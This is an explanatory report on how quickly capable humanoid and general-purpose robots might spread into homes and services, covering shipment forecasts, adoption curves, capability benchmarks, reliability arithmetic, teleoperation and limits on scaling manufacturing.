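# How fast capable robots would enter homes and services, judged by past adoption lags

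## What is being forecast and how adoption is measured

General-purpose robots are meant for many kinds of manual work, unlike the single-purpose robots that factories have used for decades or the robot vacuum cleaners common in homes. A capable robot would do a useful range of manual tasks in places it had not seen before, with nobody steering it. Many developers are giving their machines a roughly human shape, with arms, hands and usually legs, and most published forecasts count these humanoids. How quickly capable robots would reach homes, restaurants, shops and care homes is a question of diffusion, the spread of a technology through the households or firms that could use it. Economists have long records of how earlier machines spread, from refrigerators to factory motors, but almost no such records yet for general-purpose robots, and the forecasts differ by decades.

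### The forecasts

Bank of America's analysts have published some of the largest forecasts. They expect manufacturers to ship 90,000 humanoid robots in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, and they expect 3 billion to be in use by 2060, according to Lichtenberg's *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (2026). Homes would hold 62% of the 3 billion, or about 1.9 billion. Warehouses and factories would get humanoids first, and Lichtenberg puts their arrival in homes in the 2040s. Macquarie's *Are we turning a corner on the humanoid robot age?* (2023) gives an older timetable, based on research its Tokyo analysts published in September 2022. Those analysts expected humanoids to take over repetitive or dangerous factory tasks up to the mid-2030s, and to start entering households only between the late 2030s and the 2050s.

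Market research firms mostly forecast to nearer dates. In April, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) put shipments in 2030 at more than 510,000. By October, IDC had raised the figure to more than 750,000, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). Smart Analytics Global expects 500,000 in 2030 and no real mass market for household humanoids within five years, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Berg Insight forecasts 26 million a year by 2040, according to AZoRobotics' *Annual Humanoid Robot Shipments to Reach 26 Million Units Worldwide By 2040* (2026).

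Even this year's humanoid robot shipments are hard to forecast. Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 estimate for China alone from 28,000 to 50,000, according to Liao (2026) in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*. Bank of America's worldwide estimate of 90,000 now looks high. Counterpoint Research's August projection, in *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), is a little over 50,000.

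A question on Metaculus, a website that combines the estimates of volunteer forecasters, concerns homes more directly. *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) covers humanoids sold worldwide for domestic tasks before 2031. In October 2025, the combined estimate of 23 forecasters was 3.47 million. An earlier Metaculus round, which closed in November 2024 with 17 forecasters, had a median of 4.7 million, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 1.6 to 11.3 million.

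The Metaculus forecasters expect more humanoids in domestic work alone than Bank of America expects in factories, shops, laboratories and homes together. Assuming steady growth between the bank's figures for 2026 and 2030, its forecast totals about 2.4 million humanoids of every kind over the five years. The same calculation with Smart Analytics Global's figures gives about 1.1 million. The Metaculus forecast is weak evidence because it comes from two dozen volunteers who answered a year ago, but the gap is too wide to be explained by rounding.

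A second Metaculus question, listed on the forecaster page *Questions by exmateriae*, is whether robotics will spread widely in the US household market before 2033. In December 2026, the estimate from 18 forecasters was 3.77 "criteria fulfilled". This is a count of milestones and can't be converted into a percentage of homes.

Manufacturers publish targets for how many robots they plan to build. 1X, a Norwegian-founded company that makes a humanoid home robot named NEO, took 10,000 preorders in five days in October 2025. 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) gives a capacity of up to 10,000 robots a year and a target of more than 100,000 a year by the end of 2027. Buyers pay $20,000 outright or $499 a month, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*.

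### Three clocks

Forecasts like these often merge three questions: when robots will become capable, how fast factories can build them, and how fast people and firms will adopt them.

On capability, Rivière and Denain, of the research institute Epoch AI, judged robots task by task on reliability, speed, cost and transfer, meaning the ability to handle new objects and rooms. They found that navigation is in commercial use, with robots delivering food in several cities, but that most household and industrial tasks are not yet at that stage. On a Metaculus (2024) question, 53 forecasters expected a reliable, general household robot in August 2032, with a range from April 2029 to June 2038. Other forecasters on the same site expect households to have bought millions of robots before August 2032. Both forecasts can be right if people buy robots that are not yet reliable, perhaps using teleoperation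 (control by a person at a distance) for the hard parts, but otherwise the two groups disagree.

A low price is a separate milestone. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030, up from about 45% the previous October. A robot could meet those conditions and still be poor at housework.

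In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work and ask how many the world could make. A new program can run on a million computers within days, but building a million robots takes factories, motors and gearboxes. 1X calls humanoids a manufacturing problem rather than a robotics one. The Next Web takes nearly the opposite view, that opening the factory is the easy part and it is still unclear whether the robot can do enough in a real home to be worth the money.

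Tesla's record favours the second view. The company has had an unconfirmed internal target of producing a million Optimus humanoids a year from Shanghai. Yet in October 2026 it moved customer deliveries to late 2027, citing problems with hands, durability and AI (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). A year earlier, 161 forecasters on a Metaculus (2024) question had already allowed for delay, putting the date when US consumers could get the robot at May 2029.

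Uptake is the part of the delay that remains once a working machine is on sale in quantity, and forecasters rarely isolate it. Macquarie attributes the long wait for home robots partly to carpets, stairs, children, pets and the difficulty of judging how hard to grip, which are all problems of capability. It also lists regulation, responsibility for accidents, value for money and buyers' patience with faulty early versions. If engineers solved grip and stairs in 2028, only part of the delay to the late 2030s would disappear, and the bank gives no way to tell how much.

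The three processes overlap. Companies build factories before their robots work well, and they use what they learn from early customers to improve later models. Still, the number of robots in use cannot exceed the number built minus the number scrapped, or the number buyers want at the current price. The lower of these two limits at a given time determines how fast adoption proceeds.

### Ownership share, the S-curve and the lag

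The basic measure of uptake in homes is the ownership share: the percentage of households that have at least one of the machines, whether they bought or rent it. Plotted over the years, it usually traces an S-curve, with a slow start, a fast middle and a levelling off. The standard formula for such a curve is the logistic:

$$S(t)=\frac{K}{1+e^{-r(t-t_0)}}$$

Here S(t) is the ownership share in year t, K is the ceiling at which it levels off, t₀ is the year it reaches half that ceiling, and r sets the steepness. Ownership takes about 4.4/r years to climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling, or about 13 years when r = 0.34.

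While the share is still tiny, the formula reduces to exponential growth, so early sales help estimate the growth rate, r, but hardly help estimate the ceiling, K. A gadget that ends up in 5% of homes and an appliance that ends up in 90% can have identical sales for years. Macquarie handles this by assuming that humanoids will follow a curve like that of battery electric cars, which is an assumption about both the ceiling and the speed of adoption.

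Measured adoption also depends on which machines count as robots. In 2015 Juniper Research forecast that more than one in ten US households would own a consumer robot by 2020, up from fewer than one in 25. Siegel (2015), in *Robots to reside in more than 1 in 10 American households*, asked what those robots would look like and do. Under this measure, a household with a robot vacuum cleaner would count the same as one with a machine that cooks dinner.

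Takeoff is the point at which a new product's sales turn sharply upward after a slow start. Humanoid robot shipments rose 508% in 2025, according to an IDC count reported by CGTN (2026), and 432% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. That looks like a takeoff for robots used in research and stage performances, but home sales have barely begun, since 1X planned its first customer deliveries for 2026.

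An adoption lag is the time between two stated points in a technology's spread, and the choice of points can change its length severalfold. In the United States, for example, Raytheon engineer Percy Spencer applied for a patent on the microwave oven in 1945, and Raytheon began selling a large oven to restaurants in 1947. Tappan introduced a home model at about $1,300 in 1955, and Amana introduced a countertop model at about $500 in 1967. Federal energy surveys found a microwave in 8% of homes in 1978, 14% in 1980, 34% in 1984 and 61% in 1987, so ownership passed 10% in about 1979 and half in about 1986.

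| Starting point | Years to 10% of households | Years to 50% of households |
|---|---|---|
| Patent application (1945) | 34 | 41 |
| First sale, to restaurants (1947) | 32 | 39 |
| First home model (1955) | 24 | 31 |
| First popular countertop model (1967) | 12 | 19 |
| 10% of households (about 1979) | – | 7 |

Seven years and forty-one years are both correct readings of this record, depending on the row used. For a forecast that starts once robots are capable, the 1967 row is probably the closest match, because by then the oven worked, fitted on a kitchen counter and had a price many families could consider. The earlier rows include years of engineering, which belong to the capability clock.

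### Shipped, owned and working

Most humanoid statistics are counts of shipments, and the firms that compile them disagree. For 2025, IDC counted about 18,000 humanoids, while Omdia counted 13,000, a figure given in Shanghai Municipal Government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026). Three firms' figures for the first half of 2026 differ on the total, on the two leading Chinese makers and, above all, on who is using the robots.

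| Count for January–June 2026 | All humanoids | AgiBot | Unitree | Where most of them went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, via Koetsier | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 | about 5,000 | 69% to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | about 9,700 | over 7,000 | over 60% to entertainment, performance, data production and research |
| Smart Analytics Global, via TechRepublic | about 19,100 | about 8,400 | about 5,900 | over 70% to industrial and commercial uses |

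The differences in the last column probably come more from how firms categorize robots' uses than from the robots themselves. One firm could count a robot rented to dance at a shop's opening as entertainment, while another could count it as commercial use. Either way, a shipment figure is weak evidence of how much work robots do. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimated that customers worldwide installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025, but that the number working was in the low thousands. Most of the others had gone to entertainment, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026).

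Orders are even weaker evidence. Agility Robotics, a US maker of warehouse humanoids, has a $300 million order for 1,000 robots from a related party and commitments covering nine facilities. Nexithon Technologies found that its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $174,362, with no robot sales. The 10,000 preorders for NEO are similar promises, and 1X was first sending the robots it had built to its own employees to test at home.

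Shipments are also a yearly flow, whereas Bank of America's 3 billion is a stock, the number of machines in use at one time. If a humanoid lasted ten years, keeping 3 billion in service would take 300 million new ones a year, more than eleven times Berg Insight's figure for 2040. The number of units in homes also differs from the number of households that own one, because some households would have two or three. The effect on housework or employment depends mostly on daily use, which is a separate measure.

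### Homes and services

Homes and services need separate forecasts because they have different buyers and different units. A household decides once, usually about one machine, and weighs it against its members' time. A hotel chain weighs robots against wages, may put a dozen in each building, and can order for hundreds of sites in one contract. For services, the ownership share is therefore a share of sites, and a second figure is needed for how much of the work the robots do. Macquarie cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of this second kind, that humanoids could meet 2% of the world's demand for elderly care by 2035. The forecast does not separate care in private homes from care in institutions.

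A company's total output may not show how many of its robots go to homes and how many go to businesses. Besides taking preorders from households, 1X has agreed with the private equity firm EQT to place up to 10,000 NEOs in EQT's companies between 2026 and 2030, The Next Web reported. That agreement alone could match all the household orders placed during the five-day rush.

Recent shipments also give some reason to doubt the usual expectation that factories will adopt humanoid robots before services do. Bank of America cited a Counterpoint projection that logistics, car making and other manufacturing would account for 72% of humanoid installations by 2027, and retail and services for 12%. But Counterpoint Research found that in the first half of 2026, 13% of shipments went to manufacturing, 5% to warehousing and logistics, and roughly 19% to service and guidance, a category that includes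 unstaffed pharmacies.

The word "humanoid" is another source of error in both markets. Lichtenberg reported that Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that created the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has dismissed Elon Musk's vision of domestic humanoids as "pure fantasy thinking" and expects successful robots to have wheels and not look human. If Brooks is right, humanoid forecasts could be badly wrong even if robots spread fast, and the ownership share would have to include any machine that does the job.

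## What home and service robots can do at the end of 2026

By the end of 2026, robots could carry meals along city streets, pick goods in warehouses and fold towels for commercial laundries. None on sale could do ordinary household chores without a person's help. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, give the most detailed picture of robots' abilities between these two levels. For each of 14 tasks, they assessed the best robot of any shape, excluding machines that followed a script or that a person steered. They finished in February, and the field changes a lot in ten months, so their ratings are better read as a minimum than as a measure of what robots could do by the end of the year.

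### Household chores

The five ratings, from lowest to highest, are early research, "significant limits in lab", "validated in lab", pilot, and production deployment. No household chore had been rated above "validated in lab".

| Chore | Rating, February 2026 | Success | Speed | Transfer to new homes or objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry | Validated in lab | 95% on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on jeans | About 5 times slower than a person on towels, at least 10 times on jeans | Yes: 50 new items in a new home |
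| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Often fails at the first try | Slow; companies speed up their videos as much as tenfold | Yes, to new homes and new items |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Separate parts only | About 40% slower at the dishwasher, other robots at least 4 times slower | Claimed for wiping and putting away |
| Taking out the trash | Significant limits in lab | Separate parts only | About 10 times slower | Hardly tested |
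| Cooking simple meals | Early research | Single skills only | 2.5 times slower for a sandwich | None |

The laundry figures come from Physical Intelligence, a US company that develops robot software. Its robots can fold shirts, but only if somebody has already buttoned them, and an inside-out T-shirt takes them about twenty times as long as it takes a person. For tidying, the company trained a model on data from about 104 homes and tested it in homes not included in that data. It did almost as well as a comparison model trained in the test homes. This is the best evidence so far that varied training data can make a robot's skills transfer to new homes, at least for picking things up and putting them away.

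Robots have demonstrated that they can more or less do each part of cleaning a kitchen, but no robot does the whole job. A robot from Figure, a US humanoid maker, loads and unloads a dishwasher, adds detergent and starts the cycle, but it can't handle forks or knives, and Figure has not shown it in a second kitchen. Physical Intelligence's robots wipe counters, scrub a greasy pan and put things away in cupboards. A robot from Sunday, a company that was still at an early testing stage in February, handles cutlery. Nobody has tested the variations common in real kitchens, such as dried food or a dishwasher that is already nearly full.

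Two robots have each done part of the job of taking out the trash. In a training warehouse, Tesla's Optimus picked up a bag, lifted the lid of an outdoor bin and dropped the bag in, without walking. A wheeled robot from Loki Robotics took a bag out of a building by elevator, but it could not close the bag because it had only one arm. Neither robot lifted a bag out of an indoor bin. Robots have also grilled meat and made an omelet, but people did the peeling and chopping beforehand. No robot has learned a new recipe from a few demonstrations.

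Most of these robots run on foundation models, which developers first train on large, general collections of data and then adjust to a particular task. The Toyota Research Institute compared one such model with single-task specialists over 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated attempts, and the general model matched or beat the specialists on nearly every task. The adjustment still takes human work. A roboticist who had set a series of hard manual challenges explained in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that a person teleoperates the robot through the task hundreds of times, and the developers train a model on the recordings. He had expected turning a key or spreading peanut butter to require a sense of touch, but within months Physical Intelligence's robot did both using only cameras. Its success rate across the challenges averaged about 52%, and the company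 did not show it opening any other locks.

Robots succeeded much less often in a broader test. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that robots failed roughly 88% of household tasks in Stanford's latest AI Index. This is compatible with the earlier results because Rivière and Denain looked for the best robot at each chore, and companies choose which chores to film. A buyer would get performance closer to the average.

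Since the summer, the most visible progress in home robots has been in hands. In July, 1X gave NEO new tendon-driven hands with touch sensors and protection against water. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Робот NEO от 1X получил новые суперчувствительные кисти с 25 степенями свободы*, reports that they have 25 degrees of freedom, can be positioned to within 0.2 millimetres, and can close zips and put Lego together. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judged that NEO still lacked the reliable autonomy needed for everyday chores. Tesla's decision in October to postpone Optimus deliveries, partly because of its hands, suggests that good hands are still hard to make durable.

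### Why navigation came first

Robots were moving goods and people long before they could clear a table. Wheeled robots have delivered food for Uber Eats in parts of Japan for nearly two years, Aethon's robots navigate multi-floor hospitals, and WHILL's driverless wheelchairs take passengers between floors at Narita Airport. Most of these services operate only in small areas or buildings that the operator has already mapped, so Rivière and Denain classify food delivery as a pilot.

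They explain navigation's head start over handling objects by how forgiving movement is. A robot can be ten centimetres off course when it crosses a room and nobody will notice, but with the same error when it reaches for a glass, it will miss the glass or break it. Handling also involves contact. The robot has to press hard enough to hold an object without crushing it, and the right force differs between a cardboard box and a bag of crisps. Simulators reproduce movement through space better than they reproduce contact, so developers can do more of the training for navigation cheaply on a computer.

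A robot that moves about can also usually stop safely when it is unsure, although delivery robots occasionally get stuck in the middle of a road. But stopping doesn't help a robot that is holding a full pan.

Robots already handle objects in production where the operator can simplify the job in the same way. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks items from storage pods and stows them at close to human speed. It works in an area that people do not enter, and calls a worker when it meets something it can't handle. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people, but an employee has to bring it to the right spot. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such machines succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. Homes offer none of these simplifications, and owners would not want to retrain a robot whenever they bought new pans.

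### Reliability over a whole chore

The difference between 99% and 99.9% sounds slight, but it decides whether a home robot is useful. A chore is a chain of steps, and one bad step can spoil it. If a robot gets each step right with probability p, and a chore has n steps, it completes the chore with probability pⁿ. With m chores a day, the average number of days between failed chores is

$$T=\frac{1}{m\,(1-p^{\,n})}$$

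The table applies this to a household that gives its robot three chores a day, each of 20 steps.

| Success per step | Chores completed | Failed chores |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 2.6 a day |
| 95% | 36% | 1.9 a day |
| 99% | 82% | one about every 2 days |
| 99.9% | 98% | one about every 17 days |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | one about every 5½ months |

The top row happens to match the AI Index figure. A robot can look competent in nearly every motion yet finish almost no chores. Rivière and Denain suggest that a robot able to do laundry and cleaning with more than 90% reliability would create a large consumer market. At three chores a day, a robot with 90% reliability would fail about once every three days. Early enthusiasts might put up with that, but it seems a poor standard for an appliance in an ordinary home.

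The formula is too pessimistic because it assumes that the robot can't correct its mistakes. If the robot repairs a fraction c of its errors, the error rate per step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − c), so repairing nine errors in ten raises a 99% success rate per step to 99.9%. Physical Intelligence's tidying robot already corrects some of its mistakes by trying again after it misses. Better judgment about what is going wrong could help more than finer motor control. Anthropic, an AI developer, has tested language models as supervisors of robot-control models and found that newer ones are better at recognizing when a proposed movement will fail. Supervision still made results slightly worse on tasks that the control model could already do, but the strongest supervisors improved results on tasks it could not do alone.

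The formula also treats errors as independent, so it overestimates reliability in some homes and underestimates it in others. A robot that can't work one family's drawer catches will fail at them every day, while the same robot next door may run for weeks without trouble. This variation, which an average success rate doesn't show, is why transfer matters so much for homes.

High reliability is also slow to prove. After N attempts without an error, one can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/N, so showing 99.9% reliability takes around 3,000 flawless attempts. On real hardware, somebody has to put everything back after each attempt, a burden that *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* discusses. Few published trials are that long. Nexithon Technologies reported that PIABOT's G2 robot completed 2,283 factory tasks in eight hours without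 an error. By the same rule, that puts its error rate below about 0.13% for that job on that day. A DYNA Robotics robot worked through more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with a 99.4% success rate and no human intervention.

A robot's failures matter less when someone nearby can fix them. DYNA's robot at Monster Laundry folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. The some 2,000 rejects, about 22 a day, are a small nuisance because laundry staff can refold a towel in seconds. Hotels, restaurants and care homes also have staff on hand, and one trained employee can look after several robots.

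The slowness seen in robot videos would matter little in a home if the robot worked while everyone was out, but then nobody would be there to pick up a dropped plate or turn off the tap. If the owner has to stay within earshot, much of the benefit is lost. Most failures would be trivial, such as a shirt left in a heap, but suppose one in a hundred breaks something valuable or causes a leak. If the robot completed 99% of steps successfully, a household would have two such accidents a year. At 99.9%, it would have one about every five years. One family might accept that, but a million such homes would still have more than 200,000 accidents a year. Cooking is riskier still, because the timing leaves no room for a second try and the worst errors involve fire.

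### Operators behind the robots

Teleoperation lets companies sell robots before they reach these levels. An operator can take over when the robot gets stuck or steer it through the whole job, and the recordings become training data. Loki Robotics has run cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, and its operators had to help with many unusual situations.

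How far this can go depends on how much help each robot needs. This example uses the same household, with its 60 steps a day, and assumes that the chores take three hours in total, an operator needs five minutes to sort out an error, and each operator spends five hours of a shift steering robots.

| How the robot works | Operator time per robot per day | Robots per operator | Operators on duty for a million robots |
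|---|---|---|---|
| Operator steers throughout | 180 minutes | fewer than 2 | 600,000 |
| Alone, 99% success per step | 3 minutes | 100 | 10,000 |
| Alone, 99.9% success per step | 18 seconds | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The real numbers would be higher, since many households would want their kitchens cleaned at the same hour of the evening and operators need days off. A robot also has to detect that it has failed before it can call for help. Still, the table shows that teleoperation can support the first tens of thousands of home robots at almost any level of ability. Millions of robots would have to do nearly all of the work alone, though they could fail ten times as often as robots with no operators to call on.

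NEO is the main test of this approach in homes. In July, Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, expected it to reach American homes at the end of 2026, with operators steering it at first, and noted the privacy doubts this raised. In late October, NEO was on sale, but an operator in a virtual-reality headset still controlled it, according to *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра. It remains unclear how many NEOs, if any, 1X has delivered to paying households, and what share of their work the operators do. If operators do nearly all of it, a NEO delivery in 2026 is better evidence of people's willingness to let a remote worker into their homes than of what robots can do.

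### Humanoids at work

Workplaces have a longer record, and Agility Robotics has the most open accounts. Its humanoid, Digit, mainly moves totes, the plastic boxes warehouses use to store and carry goods. Before it went public in November, Agility had to file a detailed disclosure, Form S-4, with the US securities regulator. The company reported net sales of $1.8 million and an operating loss of $140 million for 2025, according to Crowe (2026), *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*. About 63.5% of those sales were to related parties, according to a calculation by the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost (钛媒体, 2026) in *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析*.

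Agility says its Digit robots have worked more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites. That is about what 31 full-time employees work in a year. The company quotes a rent of about $8,500 a month, including maintenance, for its next model, Digit 5. At that rate, its entire revenue for the first half of 2026, $174,362, would cover six months' rent for three or four robots. Older Digits may rent for less and trials may be free, so more are probably at work, but the known fleets are all small. Agility's slides list three Digits at the logistics company GXO and eight at the car-parts maker Schaeffler, though Schaeffler counts three. Toyota's Canadian factories have contracted for seven.

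GXO's warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, is the best-documented site. Agility's Digit started there in mid-2024 and had moved more than 100,000 totes by November 2025. TMTPost calculates that this is about 196 totes a day for the whole site, roughly what one experienced worker moves in a shift. At Agility's reported 98% accuracy, about four of those 196 would go wrong. GXO still gave the 100,000 figure in October 2026, so the pace since November 2025 is unknown.

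A robot that costs less per hour than a worker can still cost more per task if it is slow. Agility's Digit costs about $14 an hour to rent if it runs 20 hours a day, against $30.50 for a warehouse worker with all employment costs included. 钛媒体 points out that if the robot moves a fifth as many totes an hour as the worker, each tote costs 2.3 times as much to move. By the same arithmetic, the robot would break even at a little under half the worker's pace.

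The current Digits also work inside cages or in separate zones because they can't yet detect people, according to New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)*. They therefore can't work in a hotel corridor or a care home. Agility has designed Digit 5 to work safely around people and plans to make it generally available by the end of 2027, but had built only about ten of them by this autumn.

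Chinese companies ship far more humanoids, and some of those humanoids do factory work. PIABOT's robot cut the time to make a seat-belt part from 18 seconds to 12.9, and Aitu's sewing robots separate pieces of fabric with 97% success. These robots each do one narrow job in a fixed place, so they are closer to older factory automation than to capable robots. LinkerBot's founder estimates that humanoids at work worldwide number in the low thousands, which is still the most plausible estimate.

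Customers are nevertheless ordering more. GXO will put Digits in two more warehouses in early 2027, and in November it signed a letter of intent with another US maker, Apptronik, for up to 1,000 humanoids over four years. Its chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, has said the company has not yet made a return on its humanoids and expects that to take a couple more years.

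## How fast robots could be manufactured

The world's factories shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). At that rate, the 1,000 that GXO may take over four years are less than a week's output. If robots became capable, orders could jump from thousands to millions, and how fast factories could make them would start to matter. Estimates of the output factories could reach within three to five years range from a few million robots a year to a billion.

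### Converting the car industry

The billion comes from Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025). Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, starts with humanoids that cost about $100,000 each, at perhaps 10,000 a year. He then applies a learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. If L is the learning rate, C₀ the starting cost and d the number of doublings, the new cost is

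$$C = C_0\,(1-L)^{d}$$

Solar power became about 20% cheaper with each doubling of production, and estimates for other industries run from 5% to 40%, so Todd uses 20% for robots. A thousandfold increase in production takes ten doublings, which would cut the cost to about 11% of the original, or roughly $10,000, about what a car costs to make. Because a humanoid contains only a tenth of a car's materials, he thinks the cost could eventually fall tenfold again, to $1,000. He doubles this to $2,000 in case the parts for fine movement stay hard to make.

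Small changes in the learning rate make a big difference over ten doublings. At 10% the robot would cost $35,000, and at 30% it would cost $2,800. The starting price is also uncertain. CGTN reported that IDC put worldwide humanoid revenue in 2025 at about $440 million, which works out to roughly $24,000 for each of the 18,000 robots shipped. But many of those were small models for stages and classrooms, and a full-size robot with hands good enough for housework could still cost several times as much.

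Todd bases his estimate of demand on the hourly cost of running a robot. A $10,000 robot that works around the clock for three years costs about 40 cents an hour in hardware. Maintenance roughly doubles that, and electricity adds 3 cents. Computing might cost $10 an hour at first, but that would become negligible within six years if the price kept falling by two-thirds every year. He concludes that robots able to replace workers would be so much cheaper than wages in rich countries that demand could quickly reach a billion robots a year. He expects less demand if the robots work badly.

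To see whether anyone could build that many, he compares weights. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kg each, and a humanoid weighs about 80 kg. If converted car factories were half as efficient per kilogram at making robots, they could produce

$$\frac{90\text{ million}\times 1{,}500\text{ kg}}{80\text{ kg}}\times 0.5\approx 840\text{ million robots a year}$$

Todd rounds this to a billion robots a year and suggests that converting car factories to make them might take under five years, since car companies switched to making planes and tanks within a few years in the Second World War. He expects it to take far longer without the car factories. Tesla roughly doubled its car output in many of its early years, and at that pace it would take 17 years to go from 10,000 robots a year to a billion.

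Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, thought converting factories to build robots would take about five years if people treated it as urgently as a war. He guessed it would take about one year with artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) directing everything. Such an AI could study the records of Tesla, Boston Dynamics and other manufacturers, and within a week write a plan for refitting factories to build a million robots a year, which might take six months to carry out. He argued that physical obstacles can't be what sets the pace at most companies, because SpaceX seems to move about five times faster than its rival Blue Origin.

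In reply, Todd found a further fivefold speed-up from superintelligence plausible, but he was less sure about the version run by people. Going from 10,000 to a billion in five years means growing tenfold every year, which wartime industry didn't quite manage. By Kokotajlo's own rough reading, combat aircraft production rose tenfold in a year or two and then about doubled each year. On that path, humanoid production would take about 15 years to reach a billion a year.

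Kokotajlo argued that car and humanoid factories are similar, because both products use batteries, motors, chips and sensors, and neither needs a clean room. A reader who replied to Todd thought surgical robots and chip-making chambers were closer comparisons, because both have many joints or tight tolerances and people still largely build them by hand. This reader estimated that moving from laboratory to mass production would take 20 years, and thought the main obstacle would be getting parts through several layers of suppliers. That estimate looks too pessimistic now that Chinese companies build humanoids by the thousand, but the point about suppliers still holds.

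### Output in 2025 and the trouble with a small base

Denain and Rivière assume the same leap in capability as Todd but estimate output from growth records, factory space and parts. Their 2025 figures show how unusual humanoids are.

| Type of robot | Built in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
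| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |

Nobody expects humanoid output to keep doubling every six months. At that rate, annual output would pass a billion in 2033 and reach two robots for every person on Earth in 2035. Doubling from 16,000 a year takes a couple of extra factories, but doubling from 5 million takes about ten more plants the size of Tesla's in Texas and enough suppliers to support them. Demand from laboratories and stage shows will not grow a thousandfold either. Denain and Rivière therefore put more trust in the trend for quadrupeds, which customers buy for inspection and security work.

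The growth rate matters much more than the starting output. Estimates of 2025 output range from 13,000 to 18,000 robots, a difference of less than three months' growth if output doubles every six months. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes five years, but it takes ten if output doubles every 12 months.

### What sudden demand has done before

A capable robot would cause a jump in demand, so Denain and Rivière looked at six earlier jumps, most of them in wartime. The last column below shows how humanoid production would grow if it matched each industry's growth after its jump, starting from 50,000 a year, about the output of 2026.

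| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Years for humanoids to reach a billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0× | 4.65× | 6 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 7 |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 10 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 15 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0× | 1.7× | 19 |
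| Small camera-steered drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 36 |

None of the six grew fast enough to support a billion robots a year within five years, even if its wartime pace had lasted that long. Rubber came closest, but it started from almost nothing.

Denain and Rivière use the record in a way that favours robots, because they multiply an industry's existing growth and robot output is already growing fast. In the past cases they consider most comparable, the shock multiplied growth by 1.4 to 2.2. In their scenario, the shock comes at the end of 2027, when the world is making 200,000 humanoids a year and output is doubling every nine months. The shock raises annual growth from 2.5 times to between 3.5 and 5.5 times, and output reaches 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

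### Factories and gearboxes

Building factories would delay production, but probably not by many years. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China could realistically be built in six to nine months if funding is unlimited, compared with two years or more in most Western countries. Western companies could save time by converting car plants. Ford took eight to ten months to convert a factory in Louisville to electric vehicles. China's speed matters more at present because Chinese manufacturers shipped over 97% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026 (TechNode, *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments*, 2026).

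Labour would not be a serious limit either. Building 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, which would need about 40,000 workers to build and then 40,000 to 120,000 to run. Most of the jobs need no advanced skills, and the staff could train while the plants were being built.

Parts are a bigger problem, especially reducers. A reducer is a precision gearbox between a motor and a joint that trades speed for turning force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. The simple model that Denain and Rivière priced needs six planetary reducers, for heavily loaded joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal ones, often in the elbows. Manufacturers worldwide make about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. Each supply would be enough for only 500,000 such humanoids a year, even if every other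 customer, including the makers of factory arms, got none.

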